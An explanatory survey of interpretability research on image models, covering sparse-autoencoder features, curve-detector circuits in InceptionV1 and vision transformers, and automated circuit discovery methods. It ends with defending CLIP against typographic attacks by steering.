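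The contextual dependency score measures how far the activation moves. If the two activation maps were piles of sand, this would be the least total distance one would have to carry the sand to turn one pile into the other. The researchers averaged this distance over the five images that activate a feature most and divided it by the diagonal of the grid. Most features scored low, but separate groups of high-scoring features made up between 15% and 32% of the dictionary in three CLIP models.

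High-scoring features were active mainly on the high-norm outlier tokens. In CLIP ViT-B/16, their average activation was 83 on outliers and under 2 on other tokens. The outliers moved unpredictably when the crop shifted by a single patch, so whether a patch is an outlier depends on its context as well as its content. Ro and colleagues call the two groups of features local and global. They subtracted each group from the patch tokens and trained simple classifiers on what remained. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, followed by the overlap score for segmentation.

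| CLIP model | Intact | Without global features | Without local features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8% / 25.9 | 75.5% / 26.0 | 64.9% / 11.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.8% / 26.7 | 81.3% / 26.4 | 78.3% / 13.9 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | 80.7% / 24.9 | 82.1% / 24.0 | 82.9% / 15.5 |

Segmentation clearly needs the local features, although they are also the larger group, so removing them takes away more of the dictionary. In classification with larger images, removing either group improved accuracy, so each group must carry enough information to identify the image. The name "global" may also not fit every feature in the high-scoring group. A high score shows that a feature's position is unstable, and the images that activate these features most strongly often have no obvious theme. Some of these features may reflect the model's use of empty patches to store information more than anything in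 the photograph.

### Instability between training runs

SAE training starts from random weights, and two runs on the same activations can end with different dictionaries. In the toy example, lettering alone and a mixture of fur and wheels both account for the same vector, so two such dictionaries may score almost equally on the training objective. A large dictionary can also split one broad feature into narrow ones in many ways.

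Chiaburu and colleagues cite several recent studies that describe SAE features as fragile. One of the researchers they cite, Gonçalo Paulo, had trained SAEs with Nora Belrose on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, using different random seeds, and found that only about 30% of the features recurred. To address this problem in vision models, Thomas Fel and colleagues designed archetypal SAEs, which build each feature's direction from averages of real activations. This gives training less freedom to settle on arbitrary directions.

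Instability affects some of the findings above more than others. If suppressing a feature changes the predicted species of a bird, that direction affects the model's output whether or not another run would have found it. Claims that a model lacks a feature, such as the missing Brazil feature in DINOv2, are less secure because a second dictionary might contain it. Histories of single features are also less secure, because a feature may disappear from one SAE to the next without disappearing from the ViT. Järve and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and list repeating the experiment with other seeds as future work.

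## The curve-detection circuit in InceptionV1 and in a vision transformer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a list of features, but a circuit also includes the connections between them. The curve-detection circuit in InceptionV1 is probably the best understood circuit in any image model. Researchers have since looked for the same circuit in vision transformers (ViTs). This allows a direct comparison between InceptionV1, which has to assemble shapes from small windows, and a network that doesn't.

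### Ten curve detectors

For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds most to curves that face one way, such as the top of an arch, and less and less as the curve turns away from that angle. The team chose curves because they are only slightly more complex than edges, which most researchers already agreed convnets detect. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input for an analyst to trace every connection back to the pixels.

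Calling a neuron a curve detector can mean that curves themselves excite it, rather than objects that often contain them, such as clocks. It can also mean that the neuron responds to curves of any size, colour or texture, that it responds to nothing else, or that the group of neurons covers every angle. Cammarata and colleagues tested these claims separately.

Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, taken from the whole range of one neuron's activation, to find out what else it responds to. The strong activations came from curves. But the neuron was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak activations came from images he had not labelled as curves. When the team weighted each activation by its size, full and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The team also calculated how much each neuron in the layer below had contributed, and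 found that many of the other images contained faint curves he had overlooked. In a convnet this calculation is exact, because a neuron's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of the activations below it.

Photographs with clean curves are rare, so the team also drew thousands of artificial ones, varying their angle and radius. This method comes from neuroscience, where a tuning curve shows how a neuron's response changes with one property of the stimulus. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the same series, applies it to neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Simple line drawings raised the curve neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. The neurons responded across a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness made little difference. But barely visible changes in the drawing could shift an activation by several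 standard deviations.

A radial tuning curve plots these results for a whole group of neurons together, with the angles arranged around a circle and each neuron's response drawn as a distance from the centre. The ten neurons covered most of the circle but left two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Cammarata and colleagues thought "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different angles, help fill the gaps.

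### From edges to curves in the weights

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), by the same group, explains how the network builds these neurons. The first layers contain Gabor filters, each of which responds to edges at a certain angle. The network combines these into rough line detectors, and those into cleaner line detectors and early curve detectors. It then combines lines and early curves into the curve detectors of mixed3b.

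According to Rohin Shah's summary of the work in the Alignment Newsletter, the weights from the simpler shape at each step are positive along the tangent of the shape that the network is building. For a neuron that detects an arch, the weights from a horizontal line detector should be positive at the top of the window, those from a rising line detector on the left, and those from a falling line detector on the right. An analyst can see this pattern in the printed grids.

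The circuit has about 50,000 weights. Most repeat one pattern at different angles, a property called rotational equivariance, so someone who understands the circuit for one angle understands the others. Shah estimates that this reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

Chris Olah tested this explanation by writing a replacement circuit by hand, setting its weights without looking at those of the trained network. If the explanation had left out something essential, the replacement should have failed. On drawn curves, the hand-coded neurons responded much like the originals across a range of radii and angles. Unlike the originals, they were not robust to colours and textures. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, Neel Nanda writes that researchers also inserted the hand-coded neurons into InceptionV1 and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance.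 "Mostly" is a loose measure, and the result doesn't show how much performance a version that also handled colour would recover.

### Curves that no single neuron detects

The gaps in the radial plot could mean that InceptionV1 is poor at detecting curves at some angles, or that it represents those curves as combinations of neurons, which a study of single neurons would miss. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for such combinations by training SAEs on the network's first five layers. A convnet has a vector of channel values at each position, just as a ViT has a vector for each patch, so the method needed little adaptation. Most positions in a photograph produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

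Each layer from the fourth onwards has several parallel branches, which apply convolution windows of different sizes. In mixed3b, Gorton trained the SAE only on the 5×5 branch, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors. Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at several of the angles that no neuron covered.

The SAE mainly split one double curve neuron into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both angles. Gorton suspected that the last was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double feature's strongest activation fell and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion but also shows that the choice of penalty partly determines which features an SAE finds.

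Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents selected examples. One of its assumptions also turned out to be wrong. When Gorton trained an SAE on all branches of mixed3b together, even the feature most specific to the 5×5 branch had about a fifth of its positive weight in other branches, and many features were spread across branches. SAEs trained on one branch therefore still miss some features. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so the problem affects them less than most. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) reports specialised 5×5 branches in each of the next five layers.

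Gorton's result also made it easier to compare convnets with ViTs. The original curve work relied on single neurons, which a ViT's residual stream doesn't have, but SAEs can find features in both kinds of model.

### Features in every layer of three vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a search for such features throughout a ViT. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of three Base-size models: a ViT trained with labels, CLIP, and DINOv2 with registers. They chose settings that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained by each SAE. They then described 6,600 features by hand, 200 from each of eleven layers in each model.

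Earlier studies showed the photographs that activate a feature most, but this was often not enough. A feature in an early layer may be active at only one patch, and a whole photograph doesn't show which one. The researchers therefore also displayed the patches that activate the feature most, much as language researchers do with words.

For each layer, they rated 640 of these displays, a random mixture of SAE features and neurons, without knowing which was which. They gave each display 1 point if it was interpretable, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 if it wasn't. Sixteen students with no background in the field also rated displays. Both groups found the features clearly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Scores were lower in the middle layers, where features often responded to things that are hard to name, such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

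This comparison was probably too easy for the SAEs. The "neurons" seem to be single entries of the residual stream, since the SAEs decompose that stream. Neurons inside the MLP blocks, for which Ghiasi and colleagues got recognisable pictures, would have been a harder comparison.

The described features follow the same order as in convnets, with colours and lines in the early layers and objects in the late ones. However, many early features depend on how the model divides the image into patches. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. A convolution has no comparable blind spots because it applies its window at closely spaced positions. Features deeper in the ViT are less rigid. One in layer 5 (counting from 0) responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

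The researchers also found curve detectors and repeated the test with radial tuning curves. They drew images with a curve in every patch, varying the angle and curvature. For each feature and angle, they recorded the highest activation over all patches and images. Each curve detector in the ViT's second layer responded to a particular angle, and together the detectors covered the full circle.

This reproduces one of the main results from InceptionV1, but with a narrower test than the original. The researchers kept only the highest activation at each angle, so a feature that responds only to curves of one radius would look the same as one that responds to curves of many radii.

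### Estimating the connections between features

To connect features in different layers, the researchers built a graph they call a residual replacement model. Each node is an SAE feature, and each edge joins a feature to one in the next layer. Every layer also has an error node for the part of the residual stream that its SAE failed to reconstruct. The graph has no nodes for attention heads or MLP blocks, so an edge covers everything that happens between one layer and the next.

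The importance of the edge from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here m is the score for the class in question minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. Suppose u is 3 units above its median, each unit of u raises d by 0.4, and each unit of d raises the class score by 0.5. The importance of the edge is then 3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. This estimates how much the class score would fall if u were returned to its median and only d passed on the change. The method, called attribution patching, is a fast approximation to activation patching that uses slopes instead of running the model again for each edge.

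In principle, every feature on every patch can influence every feature on every other patch. The researchers sum the importance over all pairs of tokens to get one number for each pair of features. Computing these sums directly, without first computing each pair separately, is about 200 times faster and takes a few seconds per image.

They then select the circuit backwards from the output:

1. In the last layer, take the k features that matter most for the class.
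2. In the layer before, add up the importance of each feature's edges to the features already selected, and take the k features with the highest totals.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

Earlier methods for language models ranked each feature by its total effect on the output. This ranking can select a feature that affects the output mainly through features outside the circuit, so the selected features don't form a connected chain.

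Gradients in ViTs are also noisy. To correct this, the researchers adapted LibraGrad, a method that removes or rescales some of the gradients passing backwards through attention and normalisation. With this correction, multiplying each input by its gradient and adding up the results gives the model's output exactly, apart from a bias term. SAEs divide their input by its standard deviation, which would break this property, so the researchers blocked the gradient there too.

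### How much of the class score the circuits preserve

To test a circuit, the researchers set every feature outside it to its median and measured how much of the class score remained. If m(C) is the score with the circuit C intact, m(∅) the score with every feature at its median, and m(G) the score of the full graph, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

They computed this for 1,500 ImageNet photographs at eleven circuit sizes, from no features to all of them, and reported the area under the resulting curve as a percentage.

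| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features ranked by total effect | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features ranked by edges | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features ranked by edges, gradients corrected | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Neurons ranked by edges, gradients corrected | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

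Feature circuits were far more faithful than neuron circuits. In CLIP, neuron circuits were only about seven points better than a random choice. The gradient correction contributed more than the new way of selecting features, especially in CLIP.

The 94.1% is an average over circuit sizes, not the share of the class score that one small circuit preserves. The circuits that the researchers draw and interpret have three features per layer. Since the ViT's largest dictionaries have more than 3,000 features, this is about the smallest size in the average, where faithfulness is likely to be lowest. A circuit can also score above 100%, because leaving out features that lower the class score raises the result. The researchers capped these scores at 100%, so they count as perfect matches.

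They also ran the opposite test, setting the circuit's own features to their medians and leaving the rest alone. Averaged over sizes, this removed at least 99.6% of the class score in all three models. But removing random features also removed 78% to 90%, so this test separates good circuits from bad ones less clearly. Third, they tested the connections inside the circuit by switching off the selected features in one layer. The activations of selected features in later layers fell by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits.

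For comparison, they reimplemented Cross-Layer Attribution, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues' method for convnets, and applied it to the same SAE features. Its faithfulness was 56.3% for the ViT, 41.3% for DINOv2 and 36.7% for CLIP. It did slightly better on connections between layers in two of the models and equally well in the third. The method ranks features by their effect on later layers rather than on the final output, which probably explains both results. It ran on a ViT without fundamental changes once SAEs had supplied the features.

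### The vision transformer's curve circuit

The same procedure can explain a feature instead of a class if m is the feature's activation. The researchers applied it to a feature in layer 3 that responds to upper-half curves, the shape of an arch. In layer 0, its circuit contains features for colour contrast. These combine into a line detector in layer 1, and line detectors combine into a curve detector in layer 2. The line and curve detectors together produce the arch detector in layer 3.

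InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in similar stages. It uses contrast and edges to detect lines, lines to detect early curves, and both lines and early curves to form the final curve detectors. The researchers also found curve circuits in DINOv2 and CLIP, where lines at different angles again contribute to a curve feature.

Curve features also appear in the circuits for whole classes. In the circuit for a street sign, the features that respond to the lettering detect stripes in layer 0, diagonal lines in layer 1 and curves in layer 2. From layer 3 onwards, features respond to the letters and numerals themselves.

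### Position detectors

Because of its position embeddings, a ViT can also learn features that respond to a place in the image whatever is there. Convnets have no such embeddings, although they can pick up some information from the image borders. Elena Voita and colleagues had found neurons in language models that respond to a word's position in the text. The researchers used the same measure to look for position features in ViTs:

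I = (1/T) Σ_p [ r_p log(r_p / r) + (1 − r_p) log((1 − r_p) / (1 − r)) ]

T is the number of patches, r_p is how often the feature is active at position p, and r is how often it is active overall. A feature that is equally common at every position scores zero. With natural logarithms, a feature that is always active in the top row of a 14×14 grid and never elsewhere scores about 0.26. The researchers counted any feature scoring above 0.05 as a position detector.

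In the early layers, the position detectors respond to particular rows, columns or single patches. In later layers they cover broader, vaguer areas, probably because attention has mixed information from different places. All the detectors together cover the whole image.

In the ViT, the circuit for a feature that responds to the left side of objects starts with sharply defined position detectors in layer 0, which combine into a broader one in layer 1. The broader detector contributes to the left-side feature in layer 3. But the circuit includes the error node of layer 2, so part of it depends on information that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) could not capture. A circuit in CLIP combines a detector for the bottom of the image with one for objects to form a feature that responds to the background at the bottom.

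These circuits are closer to those researchers have found in language models than to anything in the work on InceptionV1's curve detectors. They are also a reason not to treat a ViT as a convnet with a different kind of layer.

### Granny Smiths and freight cars

In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the ViT's features in layers 0 to 5 respond mainly to the colour green. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6 and one for round fruit in layer 8. A feature that responds only to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and continues to the end of the circuit, where it dominates the classification.

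An edge in this circuit can represent either a new computation or a feature that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. To separate the two cases, the researchers compared the directions of features in neighbouring layers. For every selected feature, the most similar feature in the next layer was also in the circuit, so the skip connections seem to carry much of the information forward. In other places, the circuit combines features. Two features in layer 3 had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a feature in layer 4, but their combined direction had a similarity of 0.62. The best match for any single feature in layer 3 was 0.68.

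The error node also seemed to contribute substantially between layers 8 and 9, where the Granny Smith feature first appears. It is plausible that green and round combine into "Granny Smith", but part of what produces that feature is still unexplained.

The circuits can help find misleading cues. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the final freight-car feature in the ViT depends on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers examined seven classes in which other researchers had already found such cues. They drew a circuit for one photograph from each class and picked out the misleading feature by hand. These included a feature for bird feeders in the hummingbird circuit and one for tennis courts and players in the racket circuit. They then switched those features off.

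| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Telling the class from its misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| Misleading features switched off | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

The last column gives the average chance that the model scores a photograph of the class higher than one that shows only the misleading cue. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training images of a class, served as an upper limit. Switching off one feature, found in one photograph, gave about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. The graffiti feature evidently affects other photographs of freight cars too.

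Accuracy was nearly unchanged, but the seven classes make up only 350 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so the model could have become noticeably worse at recognising freight cars without much effect on the total. The experiment also does not test the early parts of the circuits, because all the edited features were in layer 9. Like the Waterbirds experiment of Gandelsman and colleagues, it requires someone who can recognise which cue is misleading.

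### How similar the two curve circuits are

The researchers describe the ViT's curve circuit as mechanistically similar to InceptionV1's. Some of this similarity comes from their method, which averages over tokens and leaves out attention, so it always produces a chain of features from layer to layer, like the circuits people draw for convnets. They chose this form partly because they find convnet-style explanations easier to read. But the method does not determine which features appear in the chain. The researchers found that the curve feature was connected to lines, when it could have been connected mainly to colours or positions.

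The ViT circuit lacks the spatial detail of the InceptionV1 circuit. In InceptionV1, the grids of weights show where each line has to be for the curve detector to respond. In the ViT, the edge from a line feature to a curve feature is a single number, summed over all pairs of patches in an image, so it indicates that lines contribute to the curve feature but not how they have to be arranged.

The two networks may also combine lines in different ways. An early neuron in InceptionV1 has to collect line segments from neighbouring positions, whereas a whole curve can fit inside one patch of a ViT-B/16. An MLP block could then combine several line features within a single token, without attention. The corner detector that fails at patch boundaries suggests that some early features work this way, and the researchers note that early ViT features are more tied to patches than those of convnets. Their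 drawn curves can't show whether curve features do too, because each curve was inside a patch. One could test this by drawing curves that cross patch boundaries, or by blocking attention in the first few layers and checking whether the curve features still respond.

The method isn't enough to answer this question by itself. The researchers acknowledge that it captures the roles of attention and MLP blocks only indirectly, through gradients, and doesn't explain what either does. It also doesn't show when information moves from the patches to the class token, a question they leave for later work.

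The evidence for the ViT circuit is also weaker in other ways. The faithfulness scores apply to circuits for ImageNet classes, not to the curve circuit. Nobody in this project wrote replacement weights by hand, as Olah did for InceptionV1, and doing so would require an account of the attention and MLP blocks. Some of the simplest features may also come from the SAEs rather than the ViT. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse dictionary directly on small patches of photographs, with no neural network to interpret, and it learned edge detectors. An SAE on the first layer of a ViT receives something close to the original patches, so it might find edges even if the ViT had learned nothing. Training SAEs on an untrained ViT would show how much this affects the results.

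Even so, the results are good evidence that ViTs contain features for curves at particular angles and that line features contribute to them. The researchers found this in three models, one trained with labels, one with captions, and one with neither. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors only in convnets, so the small windows of convnets could have been the reason the detectors formed. The ViT results make that explanation unlikely and support universality for early visual features. Whether the circuits are also universal depends on what happens inside the attention and MLP blocks between one layer and the next.

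## Finding class and typographic-attack circuits automatically

Cammarata and colleagues spent months on ten curve detectors. A classifier with a thousand classes has too many circuits to find that way, so researchers have written programs that start from a behaviour, such as recognising zebras, and search the network for the parts that produce it. They first did this for convnets and language models. In 2026 a group at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics tried the approach used for language models on vision transformers (ViTs).

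### Searching a convnet

Hamblin and others automated the search for circuits in convnets in 2022. According to *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), their method scores each convolution kernel, the grid of weights that links two channels, and prunes the network based on those scores.

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, select neurons instead. Their method, Cross-Layer Attribution, is the one that other researchers later ran on a ViT's sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features. It starts from a few dozen images of a concept and scores every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers:

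score(m → n) = average over images of |a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖ / ∂a_m

Here a_m is the activation of the earlier neuron, and ‖a_n‖ is the overall strength of the later one's activation. The score is high only if m is active on these images and n responds to changes in m. The program picks the k neurons with the highest total scores in the first layer, then the k neurons in the next layer that depend most on those, and so on. It then goes back and forth through the layers, reselecting neurons until the selection stops changing.

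With k = 5 and 100 photographs of cars, the program found all four neurons of the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced by hand in InceptionV1, along with other neurons that respond to cars. To test whether such circuits matter, Rajaram and colleagues made a dataset called CatFish, in which each of the 20 classes combines two ordinary ones, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, in one picture. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on it, searched for the circuit for each ordinary class, and cut the circuit by zeroing its first layer and passing that change only to its second layer. After they cut the sports-car circuit, the network responded to a picture of a sports car and a loafer by spreading its probability about evenly over the classes that contain a loafer. Cutting the neurons with the largest weights, which is close to how an analyst picks them by hand, had almost no effect.

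Rajaram and colleagues also searched for the neurons CLIP uses to read text. They showed CLIP photographs of red or green traffic lights overlaid with the name of the opposite colour, and asked which colour the light was. Accuracy rose from 3% to 87% after they pruned 6% of the edges in one layer. This is a large effect for a search that used 50 images, but the task has only two possible answers, and the search images contained the same words as the attack.

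### Searching a language model's graph

In a transformer, researchers can search for connections as well as components. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can draw the model as a graph. Each node is a component, such as an attention head or MLP block, and each edge is one term in a component's input. The edge from head A to MLP block B represents A's output as B receives it. Changing that edge alters what B receives from A but not what other components receive from A.

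*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches this graph with activation patching. According to the summary in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each edge's contribution with the value from a corrupted input. If the model's output probabilities hardly change, it permanently removes the edge. In the language model GPT-2 Small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and Conmy and colleagues report that earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

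ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges at once from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass. The curve-circuit researchers applied the same approximation to SAE features. On average across several language tasks, EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input, because an estimate from a single gradient can be inaccurate when the network is strongly non-linear.

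### Corrupting an image

All these methods, like activation patching in general, need suitable pairs of inputs, and the choice of pair matters even with text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a task in which a language model has to complete a range of years. The circuit can change substantially depending on whether the year in the contrasting sentence ends in "01" or "00".

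A zebra in a photograph covers dozens of patches, so it can't be swapped like a single word in a text. Covering the zebra with a grey box would cause the same problem as in deletion tests, because the search would pick up the box's effect on the model.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses ForAug, a dataset in which one program outlined the object in each ImageNet photograph and another painted a plausible background over it. The original photograph is the clean input x, and the version without the object is the corrupted input x̃. Grass, sky and lighting stay roughly the same.

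This choice determines what the circuit can contain. If the model recognises zebras partly by the savannah around them, both images supply that cue, so cutting an edge that carries it changes nothing and the search discards the edge. Żukowska and colleagues want this, because they are studying how the model processes the object. But when they test the circuit, the discarded edges still carry activations from the image of the savannah without the zebra, so any help from the background counts towards the circuit's accuracy. Ghiasi and colleagues found that ViTs can classify some images from the background alone, so that help may be considerable for some classes.

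### How Vi-CD prunes a vision transformer

Żukowska and colleagues call their method Vi-CD, for Visual Circuit Discovery. It adapts ACDC to ViTs. Let r_u(x) be what component u writes to the residual stream for input x, and let i_uv be 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Component v then receives

input to v = Σ_u [ i_uv · r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) · r_u(x̃) ]

Edges in the circuit carry activations from the photograph with the zebra, and all the others carry activations from the photograph without it.

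Suppose three earlier components contribute 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 units of some signal to v on the clean image, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 units on the corrupted one. With all three edges in the circuit, v receives 3.5 units. If only the first edge stays, the other two carry their corrupted values and v receives 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 3.4, so removing them hardly matters, although both components are active. If only the first edge is removed, v receives 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.7.

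The program begins with every edge in the circuit and tests them one at a time. It removes an edge, measures how far the target class's score (the logit) falls on a set of 128 photographs, and leaves the edge out if the change is below a threshold δ. Each later test runs on the model as pruned so far. ACDC usually compares the full distribution of outputs, whereas Vi-CD uses only the target class's score. The researchers set δ separately for each class, aiming for circuits that kept more than 80% of the model's performance.

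Testing every edge takes time, so they simplified the graph. In a full graph, each head receives its own edges from all earlier components. Vi-CD gives the twelve heads of a layer one shared attention-input node, while each head still sends its output separately. For ViT-B, the number of edges follows from the edge types that the researchers list:

- The attention-input node of layer l can receive from the embedding, 12(l − 1) earlier heads and l − 1 earlier MLP blocks. Over twelve layers this makes 870 edges.
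- The MLP block of layer l also receives from the heads of its own layer, which gives it 13l possible edges, or 1,014 over twelve layers.
- The output can receive from the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, which adds 157.

The graph has 2,041 edges in total. If each head had its own incoming edges, the 870 edges into attention would become 10,440 and the total would be 11,611. Separate edges for queries, keys and values would raise the total to 32,491, which agrees with the figure of about 32,000 for GPT-2 Small, which also has twelve layers of twelve heads. Żukowska and colleagues say that the shared node reduces the number of edges by a factor of roughly the number of heads. That is true of edges into attention, but the whole graph shrinks by a factor of 5.7, from 11,611 edges to 2,041.

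Because of this simplification, when the program keeps the edge from an MLP block in layer 3 to the attention of layer 7, the result doesn't show which of layer 7's twelve heads uses the information.

### How accurate the circuits are

In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD's circuits recognised their class almost perfectly with about 200 of the 2,041 edges (under 10%). Results were similar for an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges to reach comparable accuracy, and plain EAP did little better on ViT-B than removing edges at random.

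This reverses the result of Syed and colleagues, who found that gradients beat step-by-step pruning in language models. One likely reason is that the two studies measure different things. Syed and colleagues checked whether a method recovered known circuits, and no circuit is known for a ViT's zebra class. Another likely reason is that gradients are noisy. The curve-circuit researchers got much more faithful circuits once they corrected for this noise. Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with EAP and EAP-IG without such a correction, so part of the tenfold gap may come from a weakness that others already know how to fix.

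The accuracy figures should also be read with care because the researchers test a zebra circuit only on photographs of zebras, and the pruning rule uses only the zebra score. A circuit that made the model answer "zebra" to everything would score 100%. In one experiment that addresses this problem, they merged the circuits of two classes and ran the result on photographs of both. They report that merged circuits could tell the two classes apart without further training, which would not be possible if each circuit just favored its own class regardless of the image.

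Żukowska and colleagues describe their work as the first to bring circuit discovery on computation graphs to vision transformers. This claim can hold at most for graphs whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, because the residual replacement model of 2025 had already connected SAE features in three ViTs with weighted edges.

### Different circuits for the same class

The researchers repeated the search 20 times for each of ten classes, with a different sample of 128 photographs each time. They compared the circuits by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits for the same class typically had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges with a similarity of 0.6 share 150 edges, and each has 50 that the other lacks.

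Circuits for related classes also overlapped more than circuits for unrelated ones. The Pembroke corgi circuit shared many more edges with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver circuit, which was closest to those for rifles. This pattern would make sense if the model uses much of the same processing for all dogs.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation within a class to redundancy. If either of two edges can perform the same function, the program removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Small differences between samples can determine which one it keeps. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem with backup heads in language models. On this view, a search returns one of many adequate circuits, and researchers should report a distribution over circuits instead of a single one.

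Redundancy is probably only part of the explanation. The similarity rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 photographs to 128. More data would reduce ordinary sampling error, but it would not obviously make the program pick one of two interchangeable pathways over the other. The edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. These are also the edges an analyst would most like to trust, because only attention moves information between patches.

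### Certifying that a circuit is stable

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, look for the parts of a circuit that don't depend on the sample. Their procedure works with any search method that scores components. For a class with 50 photographs, it deletes each photograph with probability 0.6, runs the search on the remaining ones, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if more than 95% of the runs include it, with a margin for statistical error. The procedure rules out a component if more than 95% of the runs exclude it, and abstains on the rest.

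This gives a mathematical guarantee, which is easy to follow for a single changed photograph. In 60% of the runs, the procedure would have deleted that photograph anyway, so changing it can affect at most 40% of the votes. A component with 95% of the votes must keep at least 55%, which is still a majority. In general, the number of changes that the guarantee covers is

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

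where τ is the required share of votes and p is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1, and this is the setting behind the main results for images. Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same after such a change. Their proof establishes something slightly weaker, namely that the majority doesn't flip. A component whose share fell to 55% would miss the 95% threshold in a new run and drop out of the circuit.

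They tested the procedure mainly on ResNets, where the components are channels. In ResNet-101, certified circuits used 34% of the channels and recognised their own class in 95% of ImageNet photographs. Ordinary circuits used 70% of the channels and reached 83%, while the intact network scored 78%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the certified circuits scored 94% and the intact network scored 7%.

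Anani and colleagues explain these gains by the removal of misleading cues. In a circuit for digital watches, the components on which the procedure abstained responded mostly to hands and wrists, so removing such cues may account for some of the improvement. But they too test each circuit only on images of its own class, and a network left with only the channels for crocodiles will tend to classify any image as a crocodile. The certified circuits' 98% score on ImageNet-O also suggests this bias. Its images show objects from outside ImageNet's thousand classes, so no answer can be right, and the score presumably counts the class that networks mistake these objects for. A more informative test would measure how often the crocodile circuit answers "crocodile" to pictures of other things.

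Anani and colleagues also report gains for a ViT-B/16, where the components were the 768 output channels of each MLP block. These channels correspond to entries of the residual stream, not to the neurons inside the block. The researchers certified circuits made of edges only in GPT-2 Small, where the circuits kept their accuracy on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges. Nobody has yet combined the procedure with Vi-CD, and doing so would take a lot of computation. Anani and colleagues can score each photograph once and reuse the scores in all 1,000 runs, but each of Vi-CD's decisions depends on the edges it has already removed.

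### Blocking typographic attacks with Vi-CD

Typographic attacks test a circuit better than class accuracy does, because a researcher can block the circuit and see whether the attack still works. Żukowska and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 13 words that fooled an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 when written over photographs, such as "church" and "espresso". They reversed the usual roles of the two inputs, treating the image with the word as clean and the one without it as corrupted, so that the search kept the edges that carry the attack.

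They then blocked the attack by steering, which here means subtracting a direction from a component's output. For each component in the circuit and each patch position p, they computed v_p, the average difference between its normalised outputs with and without the word. When the model runs on a new image, they change the output h_p to

h_p − α · ReLU(c_p) · v_p, where c_p = ⟨h_p, v_p⟩ / ‖v_p‖²

The number c_p measures how much of the text direction is present, and α sets how strongly to remove it. Because of the ReLU, the method subtracts the direction only where it is present and never adds it.

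| Layout of the word | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
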